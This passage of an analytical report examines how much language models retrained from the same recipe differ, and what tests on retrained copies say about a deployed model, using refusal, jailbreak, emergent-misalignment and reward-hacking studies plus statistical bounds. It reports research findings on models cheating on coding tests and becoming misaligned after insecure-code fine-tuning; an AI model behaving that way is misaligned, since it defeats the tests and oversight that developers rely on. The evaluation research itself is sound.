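| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Share of one model's "almost never refused" prompts that the other also almost never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

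"Almost never refused" means that the model refused at most one time in ten. With only 20 answers per prompt, a rate near that threshold can fall on either side by chance. This helps explain why even models from the same pretraining run agree on only 75.0% of these prompts.

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and using different data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations came in the same order in all 25 recipes. For this behaviour, knowing which data a developer used helps predict which requests a model will refuse only a little better than knowing that it is a model of the same kind. A model's pattern of refusals can also identify its pretraining run. Given one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues correctly matched all 75 of the other models to their runs. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98%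 of the time.

The results differ for a model's overall non-refusal rate, which is its average rate over all prompts. Chang and colleagues found that the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this average across the 150 models, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively.

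The post-training seed accounts for 19% of this variance, even though models that differ only in that seed correlate at 0.984. Both can be true because a correlation does not change when all prompts shift by the same amount. If a new post-training seed makes a model slightly more likely to answer every prompt, the average rate rises while the correlation stays near 1.

A single model's average rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's average, and the mean for all models was about 53%. The recipe's average is therefore a fairly good estimate of any one model's overall rate, so the overall rate comes much closer to satisfying the masking condition than the rate on a single prompt does. But a difference of 3.44 points is a serious problem for comparing recipes, because the recipe averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes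 using one model from each, the resulting order disagreed with the order of the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. The judging model often missed refusals, and correcting for its errors lowers the mean non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Errors that the judge repeated on nearly identical answers could also have inflated the correlation between models from the same pretraining run. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. In their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher in the judge's labels. The gap also persisted when the researchers replaced the safety data used in post-training.

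A more important limit is that no model had more than 1 billion weights, whereas some current open models have over 600 billion. The base models also belonged to one family, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which developers of leading models use heavily. The shares of 49%, 32% and 19% may not hold for those models.

### The same seed gives a different model

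Chang and colleagues tested whether a developer who records the seed can recreate a model exactly. They pretrained one of their base models twice more with its original seed. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, and the data came in the same order. Both reruns used the same hardware and software, which differed from those of the original run. The researchers then post-trained all three base models with the same four seeds.

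Models from different pretraining runs that used this one seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For that recipe, models with different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore recovered only a small part of the similarity between models that share a run.

The likely cause is the rounding differences that parallel hardware introduces, since each training step builds on the previous one. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one tiny disturbance early in training made two runs diverge. The change of hardware does not seem to explain the result, because the two reruns, which shared the same machines, correlated at 0.851 with each other, only slightly higher than their correlations of 0.839 and 0.842 with the original.

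Chang and colleagues also trained two models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with the original. Sharing either one made no detectable difference to the correlation between models, which was 0.822 for pairs that shared one and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

The population of runs is larger than the number of possible seeds, because each seed can produce many models unless the computation is exactly repeatable. A developer who loses the weights can't count on recovering the same model by rerunning the recipe, and testing a same-seed rerun means testing another member of the population. But these reruns all copied a single base model from one recipe, and Chang and colleagues' intervals reflect the choice of prompts, so other base models might behave somewhat differently.

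### Fine-tuning the same model again

Repeating only the last stage of training takes much less computation than repeating all of it, so researchers have done it with larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds, which changed the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already drawn five conclusions about which data and training methods worked better, and withdrew them after seeing how much a new seed could change the score.

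Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. That assumption is doubtful, since two runs scored almost the same and the third scored far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that runs occasionally fail rather than scatter symmetrically around the average.

The low-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, which may explain at least part of its lower score. In another comparison, a model trained with one seed correctly labelled 84.7% of true statements as true, while a model trained with a different seed did so for only 17.3% because it answered "unknown" instead.

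Other properties stayed almost the same. All three models reasoned in Greek, with a median of 100% Greek letters, and their reasoning varied in length only from 132 to 152 words. The Greek result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a measure at its maximum can't vary much. But the base model had never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, so the fine-tuning reliably produced the intended change.

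*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every combination of model, data and seed, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights ended with a score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A developer could have predicted from other runs that fine-tuning would make this model less safe, but not exactly how much less.

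The training method may affect how much runs differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three language models on five sequences of post-training with three seeds each, using data that favoured one party or the other in varying proportions. Unbalanced data led to an amplified preference, and this main pattern held across all three seeds. Results varied least between seeds under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model generates answers during training. A different seed can lead to different answers and therefore different rewards, which push the model in a different direction.

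Before attributing a gap between two models' scores to training, a researcher has to know how much one model's score varies when the test is repeated. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares these two kinds of variation for several methods of teaching a robot arm from examples. With ACT, models trained with different seeds differed no more than expected by chance. With SmolVLA they differed more, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. The demonstrations began with an idle period, and some models had apparently learned to imitate it more strongly than others. With Diffusion Policy, results were erratic both between seeds and between repeated tests of the same model. How much a seed matters can therefore depend on the training method, even when the task and the demonstrations are the same.

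### Misalignment and cheating

Researchers have also looked for seed effects in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each one on secure code and on insecure code, using two seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, for the five models with a statistically significant drop on at least one seed.

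| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

\* statistically significant

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as inconsistent in the last three models because it was significant on only one seed. That does not prove that the two runs differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, for example, both runs moved in the same direction, and the gap between 0.99 and 2.06 may partly reflect noise in the test. Two runs are also too few to estimate how much runs vary. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would extend from less than half the observed value to about 32 times it.

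Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, after the model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. However, the point at which misalignment appears can vary with the seed. With the first seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment after 24 of 40 steps. With the second, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after 12 steps. A developer who chose to stop at 24 steps based on the first run alone would have got a misaligned model from the second.

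Luck may matter less in other cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a solution that fitted the training data equally well without the broad misalignment. They found no strong example. They varied the recipe rather than the seed, but the result suggests that it was hard for that model to learn that task as well without becoming misaligned.

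*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in a coding model trained repeatedly by reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for cheating, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, depending on the training settings. These figures combine several runs, so they do not show how much the runs differed.

All these experiments repeat fine-tuning from a fixed base model, so they leave out the variation between pretraining runs. In Chang and colleagues' refusal data, that variation accounted for more of the variance than the post-training seed did.

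### The cost of repeating a large run

The computation needed for full retraining grows quickly with scale. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 processor-hours on A100s, which are widely used for AI. A single A100 would need about 20 months for one run. Pretraining computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would need about 1.5 million A100-hours per run, or 15 million for ten runs.

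This is why there is less evidence about larger models. The experiment on models with 7 billion weights repeated pretraining, but only for base models and with a fixed data order. The experiment that repeated pretraining and then added safety training used models with at most 1 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein used a model with 671 billion weights, but repeated only a short fine-tuning, and only twice. None of these experiments repeated the complete training of a leading commercial model.

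Extrapolating from the smaller models is not reliable either. Next-word predictions became more alike as models grew from 14 million to 410 million weights. But in Chang and colleagues' main recipe, the correlation between refusal patterns from different pretraining runs showed no steady trend. It was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. Emergent misalignment was more severe in the largest models, so its severity could vary more between runs. A developer of a much larger model would have to guess how much its failure rate might differ in another run, or pay for at least a few more runs.

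## What can tests on retrained copies add to tests on the deployed model?

Suppose the developer trains a few more models with the same recipe as the deployed model and tests them all. These retrained copies have different weights from the deployed model, but they are a direct sample of the population of runs, so testing them provides a good deal of information about that population's average failure rate, E[p(θ)]. The results are only indirect evidence about the deployed model's failure rate, p(θ*), and are almost worthless for that purpose unless training runs produce similar models, in which case they are valuable.

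### Variation between models and within them

Pick a model at random from the population and run one trial on it. Let O be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and write μ for the population average. The law of total variance splits the variance of O into a part that comes from the choice of model and a part that comes from the trial:

Var(O) = Var(p(θ)) + E[p(θ)(1 − p(θ))] = σ_B² + σ_W²

Here σ_B² is the between-run variance, and σ_W² is the variance of a trial on a fixed model, averaged over models. The two always add up to μ(1 − μ). All of this variance lies within models in population A and between models in population B.

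Now test m models with n independent trials each and average the results. Each model's score has variance σ_B² + σ_W²/n, and averaging m independent scores divides this by m:

Var(average) = σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mn)

Extra trials on the same models shrink only the second term. With m = 1, no amount of sampling brings the variance of the estimate of μ below σ_B². Take an invented recipe whose models fail in 10% of uses on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs:

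| Models | Trials per model | Standard error of the estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.05 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 3.00 points |
| 10 | 300 | 1.09 points |
| 30 | 100 | 0.77 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.55 points |

If training copies took no resources, the last row would be the best use of 3,000 trials. If training one copy takes the same resources as c trials, the most efficient number of trials per copy is √(c × σ_W²/σ_B²). For this recipe, that is about 10,000 trials per copy if c is one million.

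The formula also assumes a fresh input for every trial, but most developers test all their models on one fixed set of questions. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that collecting more answers per question does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Retraining does not reduce it either. Testing a hundred copies on the same 50 prompts would give a precise average for those prompts but would not show how the training recipe does on others.

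A shared test set helps when comparing a copy with the deployed model, because a hard question is usually hard for both and its difficulty cancels out. Wang's example is HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If the analyst ignores that both models faced the same problems, two models that each solve about half of them must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, with several answers averaged for each problem, lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

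### Apparent differences between runs

To estimate σ_B², a tester subtracts σ_W²/n, the noise from the limited number of trials, from the variance of the copies' scores. The Turkish model's three runs had 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials each, so their failure rates have a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Trial noise alone would produce about 5.4 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a between-run standard deviation of roughly 14 points, so nearly all of the spread comes from differences between the runs.

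In other cases, most of the apparent disagreement between retrained copies appears even without retraining. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined labels that sort training problems by difficulty according to a model's sampled answers. It measured agreement between two sets of problems as the share of their combined members that belong to both. With 32 answers per problem, models trained from different seeds agreed at 0.751. Labelling the problems twice with one fixed model, changing only the sampled answers, still gave agreement of only 0.798. About 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds therefore appeared without any retraining. With 128 answers per problem, the share was about 74%, but that figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

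*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that varying the seed is too expensive at large scale and proposes instead measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of one run. This captures fluctuations late in training, but it seems a risky substitute for σ_B² because checkpoints of one run share everything that happened earlier in it. Fehlauer and colleagues saw models with different seeds diverge early in training, and comparing late checkpoints from the same run would miss a difference that arose then.

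### The next model is harder to predict than the average

Let x̄ be the average score of m models and s the standard deviation of their scores. If scores follow a normal distribution across runs, the 95% interval for the population average is

x̄ ± t × s/√m

and the 95% interval for one further model from the same recipe is

x̄ ± t × s√(1 + 1/m)

The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in s and is 4.30 for three models. The second interval is wider because it also covers the next model's own deviation from the average, which would remain even if we knew the average exactly.

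| Models tested | Interval for the population average | Interval for one further model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0s | ±15.6s |
| 3 | ±2.5s | ±5.0s |
| 5 | ±1.2s | ±3.0s |
| 10 | ±0.7s | ±2.4s |
| 30 | ±0.4s | ±2.1s |
| unlimited | 0 | ±2.0s |

The three Greek fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* averaged 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The interval for the recipe's average runs from 62.9% to 84.7%, and the interval for a fourth model runs from 52.0% to 95.6%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The paper calculates that reliably detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. That many runs would show which recipe is better on average, but another model from the better recipe could still easily score below one from the worse.

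Medical statisticians face the same problem when they pool trials of a treatment from several hospitals and want to know what it will do in the next one. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* argues that the usual object of interest is the true effect in a new study and not the estimate that study will report, and it requires the new study to be exchangeable with the old ones. The corresponding interval, as given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, is

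μ̂ ± t √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

where τ̂² estimates the variance of the true effects between studies and SE(μ̂) is the standard error of their average. For a developer, τ̂² would be the estimate of σ_B² after removing trial noise. The usual version takes t with two degrees of freedom fewer than the number of studies, which for three runs makes t equal to 12.7. The paper calls this choice ad hoc, and the whole interval depends on the true effects following a normal distribution.

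Failure rates often won't. Three copies drawn from population B would all be flawless 97% of the time. Then s = 0, and both intervals shrink to a single point at 0%, although one model in a hundred fails every time. More generally, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution with such intervals even when, on average, they contain the new effect about as often as they should.

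### How many trials is a recipe's record worth?

An interval for the next model makes no use of tests on that model. A developer who has tested both the copies and the deployed model can combine the results, and the simplest way is to describe the population of runs by a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a family of distributions for a number between 0 and 1, with mean a/(a + b). If failure rates follow Beta(a, b) across runs, and the deployed model then fails x times in n independent trials, the updated estimate of its failure rate is

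(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The copies thus count as a + b earlier trials on the deployed model, a of which were failures.

Two populations with the same average of 1% show how much depends on the spread. In Beta(10, 990) the models are alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. In Beta(0.1, 9.9) the standard deviation is 3 points. About half of those models fail less than once in 10,000 uses, while one in forty fails in more than 10%. The developer knows which population applies and runs 300 trials on the deployed model:

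| Failures in 300 trials | Estimate if runs are alike, Beta(10, 990) | Estimate if runs differ widely, Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.7% |

When training runs produce similar models, 300 clean trials barely change the estimate of the deployed model's failure rate. Such a streak has about a 7% chance in that population, so the tester was probably mostly lucky. When runs differ widely, the streak has a 71% chance, and the deployed model is probably one of the many good ones. Results from the copies can also make a tester less confident. Without copies, 300 clean trials put the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. If the copies show that runs are alike, there is still a 5% probability that the deployed model's rate is above 1.2%.

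Thirty failures would be very unlikely under Beta(10, 990). A developer who saw that many should therefore doubt the assumed spread of failure rates, or doubt that the deployed model came from this recipe in the usual way, before believing the 3.1% estimate.

The total a + b has a simple meaning. For any beta distribution,

a + b = σ_W² / σ_B²

so perfect knowledge of the population is worth σ_W²/σ_B² trials on the deployed model. In population A this ratio is infinite, and testing the deployed model adds nothing. In population B it is zero, and a single trial overrides whatever the copies showed. The average μ fixes the value toward which the copies pull the estimate, but the between-run variance determines how hard they pull.

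For common behaviours, the recipe's average can have only a weak pull on the estimate for one model. Suppose a recipe's models answer 53% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. The ratio is then about 200, so knowing the recipe's exact average would be worth about 200 independent trials on the model in question. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, far more than 200. A developer who wanted only a better estimate for one model would do far better to test it on 200 more prompts than to do another pretraining run.

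A trial on a copy is never more informative about p(θ*) than a trial on the deployed model, even when failures are rare. If the average failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the standard deviation between runs is equally large, knowing that average is about as useful as 100,000 trials on the deployed model. But estimating it takes at least several hundred thousand trials across the copies, and the developer would have learned more about the deployed model by running those trials on it directly. Copies help most if their results already exist, for instance because the developer ran the recipe several times and released only one of the models.

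All this assumes that the developer knows the spread. Estimating it from the copies themselves, a method called empirical Bayes, adds error. With three copies and normally distributed rates, the 95% interval for σ_B² spans a factor of nearly 150, and with ten copies it spans a factor of seven. The number of trials the copies can stand in for is uncertain by about as much. Van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, used the same approach to estimate the true effect in one study from its own result and those of the others. In their simulations, the intervals for single studies contained the true effect substantially less often than they should have when the variance between studies was small but not negligible. This is a problem for model developers, who are most inclined to rely on the copies when they look nearly alike.

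Copies can also suggest which prompts to try. Chang's team took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model from a different pretraining run of the same recipe. The second model answered them about 93% as often as the first. But the most effective of the 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed differed. Attacks that work on a copy are therefore worth trying on the deployed model, but failure on a copy is not a reason to rule an attack out.

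### Limits without a model of the spread

Some conclusions need neither a beta nor a normal distribution. One is the limit, already mentioned, on how many models can be bad when the average is low. It is a case of Markov's inequality. For any threshold c,

share of models with p(θ) ≥ c ≤ μ/c

If the average failure rate is 0.1%, at most a tenth of the models can fail in 1% of uses or more, because a larger group would push the average above 0.1% even if every other model were perfect. Similarly, at most one model in a hundred can fail in 10% of uses or more. The limit can't be tightened without further information, because a tenth of the models could fail in exactly 1% of uses while the rest never fail.

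A one-in-ten chance of a bad model is little reassurance by itself, but combining it with a test of the deployed model gives much more. Suppose the deployed model is a random draw from the population and passes 300 independent trials. A model that fails in at least 1% of uses has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing. The chance that the developer drew such a model and it passed is therefore at most 0.1 × 4.9%, or 0.49%. However failure rates are spread around the population's 0.1% average, a random model passes with a probability of at least 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. Dividing 0.49% by 74% gives at most a 0.7% probability that a model which passed fails in at least 1% of uses. The copies alone gave 10%, and the test alone could not have given a probability without such a starting point.

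The 0.1% average is the weakest part of this argument. To show with 95% confidence that the average is that low, a developer would need to test about 3,000 separate models, once each, without a failure. Running 3,000 clean trials on only three copies would show far less, because three copies from population B would nearly always pass.

When there are only a few copies, ranking them and the deployed model by true failure rate gives another limit. If the deployed model and m copies are exchangeable, each is equally likely to rank worst, so the probability that the deployed model is worse than every copy is at most 1/(m + 1). For three copies this is 25%. To reduce it to 5%, a developer needs 19 copies, each tested enough to estimate its failure rate accurately. The calculation doesn't limit how much worse the deployed model might be.

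### Gibbs classifiers

PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is a method from learning theory for bounding a population average without training any copies. Its central object is the Gibbs classifier, which *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) defines as drawing a model at random from a distribution ρ for each new input and returning that model's prediction. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which the probability of a model falls exponentially as its training loss rises. This has the form of Gibbs's canonical distribution, with loss in place of energy, though the term "Gibbs classifier" now covers any distribution ρ.

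Write R(h) for the expected loss of a model h on a new example, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R̂(h) for its average loss on n training examples. The theorist fixes a reference distribution π before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the following then holds for every ρ at once:

E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

KL measures how far training has moved ρ from π. It is the same divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare next-word predictions, applied here to distributions over models. With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 100 and δ = 5%, the square-root term is about 7.4 percentage points, so an average training error of 2% guarantees an average true error of at most 9.4%.

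The left-hand side is an ensemble average. A Gibbs classifier draws a new model from the ensemble for every prediction, just as Kittel's defence of statistical mechanics required a new member for every measurement. A Gibbs classifier built on population B would fail in 1% of uses, as an insurer would expect, but a company that deploys one model from B never sees that rate. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, therefore stress that the classical theorem offers no guarantee for a single model. They give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer.

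They also derived an exact relation between the two quantities when each prediction is simply right or wrong. Let e₀ be the average error rate of models drawn from ρ on the inputs that h gets right, and e₁ their average error rate on the inputs that h gets wrong. Then

R(h) = (E_ρ[R] − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀)

Suppose the population's average error is 5%, and models err on 2% of the inputs that h gets right (e₀) and 32% of those it gets wrong (e₁). Then h errs on 10% of inputs, twice the average. The formula breaks down when e₁ = e₀, because other models then do equally well on both sets of inputs. In that case the average does not restrict h's error rate at all, so copies are informative about h only to the extent that they tend to fail on the same inputs.

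A company could avoid the problem by deploying a majority vote of many models. The vote can be wrong only where at least half of the voting weight is wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the Gibbs classifier's. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) review this result in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*. But the vote is a different system from any of its members, and running it takes as much compute as running all of them.

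Disintegrated bounds apply to a single model. Olivier Catoni, and separately Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, introduced them in 2007, and Rivasplata and colleagues gave a general version. The theorist draws one h from ρ and keeps it. The earlier inequality then holds for that model if R(h) and R̂(h) replace the two averages and the logarithm of ρ(h)/π(h) replaces the divergence. In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) observed that this logarithm can vary greatly between draws, which makes the bound hard to optimise during training. They replaced it with a quantity that depends on the whole distribution ρ. Their bound should be looser in theory, but it gave better results in their experiments with neural networks.

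*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) ranks these single-draw bounds one step above the classical ones in specificity, but "with probability at least 1 − δ" still describes the procedure. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains that the probability covers the draw of the training sample and the draw of the model together. If a company certified 1,000 models, each with its own independent data and with δ = 5%, it should expect up to 50 of them to have a true loss above the certified figure, and the certificates would not show which ones. The 5% also doesn't limit the share of bad models for one particular data set, because the exceptions could all come from a few unlucky data sets on which every model exceeds its bound. A training recipe fixes its data, so a developer can't read the 5% as a share of the population of runs.

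Disintegrated bounds are also hard to use in practice, because they require calculating ρ(h)/π(h), and nobody can write down the probability that an ordinary training run ends at a particular set of weights. Compression avoids this problem. If ρ puts all its probability on one model, the Gibbs classifier is that model, and KL(ρ‖π) becomes ln(1/π(h)). This is finite as long as π(h) was set above zero in advance, which is possible if π is based on the length of each model's shortest description. The classical theorem holds for every ρ at once, so it covers the chosen model however the developer chose it, and the only remaining randomness is in the data.

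*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach for language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. It compresses only the change that post-training makes to the weights, since the pretrained model is already fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a related bound to models that grade other models' work, and also states it in terms of Gibbs risks, the average losses of a Gibbs classifier. The penalty grows with the length of the description, and a description of only 1,000 bits adds about 19 percentage points to an error rate measured on 10,000 examples. The guarantee covers the compressed model, so it does not apply if a company deploys the uncompressed one.

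If a developer can still collect fresh test inputs, testing the deployed model is simpler than using PAC-Bayes and usually gives a tighter bound, because the bound doesn't include a term for how far training moved the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when data are too scarce to hold any back for testing. Both methods assume that inputs in deployment resemble the examples used to compute the bound.

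### Estimating errors from disagreement

Comparing retrained copies can give an estimate of their error rate without correct labels, a use that tests on a single model can't replace. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If both models have an error rate ε, their disagreement could lie anywhere between 0, when they make identical mistakes, and 2ε, when they never err on the same image. In their experiments it was close to ε. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average test error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7% when only the starting weights differed. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5%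 and 30.2%.

Jiang and colleagues traced this to calibration. In a task with two labels, consider all the images to which a share q of the population of runs would give the first label. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). The population is calibrated if the first label is correct for a share q of these images. A random run errs with probability 1 − q on the images whose correct label is the first, and with probability q on the rest. Its average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which equals the rate of disagreement. If 90% of runs choose the first label, both rates are 18%.

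The proof equates average disagreement with average error over the population of runs. It does not guarantee that one pair's disagreement will match either model's error, and Jiang and colleagues were surprised that single pairs came so close. In population B, even the averages differ. Two models drawn from it agree on everything 98% of the time and otherwise disagree on everything, so the expected disagreement is 1.98%, nearly double the average failure rate. The population is not calibrated, because only 99% of its models behave correctly on inputs where correct behaviour is always the same.

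Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new data set, the tester must know that the population is calibrated there, and checking this requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid needing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the gap, but thought calibration might be safe to assume for data like the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration deteriorated as disagreement grew, even on images like the training data, and was worse overall on a data set that included images from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The pattern therefore seems real, but measured calibration does not explain it well enough to predict when it will fail.

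The assumption looks especially doubtful for safety failures, though this is an inference, since both papers studied image classifiers. If a flaw in the safety data leads every run to answer the same harmful request, the copies all agree and all fail, so low disagreement would not show that the deployed model is safe. High disagreement is more useful, because when two copies treat the same request differently, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can check which. A developer could use a copy this way to pick, from millions of unlabelled prompts, the few thousand on which the deployed model's behaviour most needs human judgement.

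## Is the deployed model a random draw from its training recipe?

Tests on retrained copies are evidence about the deployed model only if it and the copies are draws from the same population. This condition fails if the tester repeats only part of the training recipe or runs a different one, or if the developer chose which model to release based on how the candidates behaved. Frigg and Werndl raised a similar objection in physics, where measurements on many copies reveal an ensemble's distribution only if somebody prepared the copies in the right proportions.

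### New post-training, new pretraining or new data

Because of the reference class problem, a model can have several probabilities of failure at once. Suppose we take the tenth of jailbreak prompts that work best on one model and want to know how often they will work on the deployed model. The earlier figure of about 93% as often was for two models that share only a recipe. In the same data from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the figure was about 99% for models that share a pretraining run and 92% for models that share neither.

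The choice of population probably matters most for peculiar failures. Some attack templates work on nearly every model, and nearly every model refuses certain requests, so any two models agree to some extent. For 1,212 prompts that each combine a template with a request, *Identically Trained Language Models* subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, leaving only what was specific to the combination. Models from the same pretraining run correlated more with each other than models that shared only a recipe, and the subtraction widened that gap from 0.210 to 0.525.

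A still wider population includes other developers' models. The nine models listed earlier from Gray Swan's cheating benchmark cheated in 18% of attempts on average, but the two OpenAI models among them averaged about 1%. A customer who knows only that a product runs on one of the nine should expect much less cheating after learning that OpenAI made the model.

An invented recipe shows why a narrower population can be a better guide to the deployed model. In this example, a model is flawed if its failure rate is above the developer's limit. One pretraining run in ten yields a bad base model, and 91% of the models post-trained from a bad base are flawed, compared with 1% for other bases. Over the whole recipe, 10% of models are flawed. If the developer post-trains the deployed model's own base model ten more times and finds no flawed model, that base is almost certainly a good one, and the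 deployed model's probability of being flawed falls to about 1%. If the developer had done ten new pretraining runs instead, the estimate would have been around 10%, which is less accurate for the deployed model but more accurate for the next model trained from scratch with the recipe.

The choice of population also determines which error bars a researcher can report. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to imitate individual students of chess, English writing and mathematics. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which they only prompted to play the student. They trained their own system three times and reported how much its scores varied. They omitted this figure for the OpenAI models because they had not trained them and could not vary the training seed. They also omitted it for the unmodified Qwen3 model, whose weights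 are public. Having the weights does not let researchers measure this variation, since a published model is only one draw from its developer's recipe.

The omission doesn't matter to a school choosing between the simulator and GPT-5.4, because the school would use the GPT-5.4 that exists, not another version that OpenAI might have trained. The variation in the simulator matters more if the school has to train its own. Given a tutor's feedback on an English essay, the simulator produced the right correction 64.2% of the time on average, against 59.5% for GPT-5.4. The standard deviation over the three runs was 2.3 percentage points, so if scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a fourth run is about 53% to 76%. The school's own simulator could therefore do worse than GPT-5.4.

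Yang and colleagues started all three runs from the same finished Qwen3 model, although they describe this as retraining from scratch. Their standard deviation therefore leaves out all variation from pretraining. It also includes variation from the selection of training examples, which changed with each run but which a training recipe, as defined here, holds fixed. In mathematics, this selection caused most of the spread.

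### How a test changes the population

Even if the population is the right one, the deployed model is rarely a random draw from it, because developers save many checkpoints during a run, abandon runs that go badly, and release a model only after it passes their tests.

Suppose 10% of a recipe's runs produce flawed models, and the developer's test rejects 80% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 produce flawed models, of which 20 pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. If the developer releases a model that passed, the probability that it is flawed is 20/875, or 2.3%. Using the 10% rate for all runs would overstate the risk by a factor of more than four.

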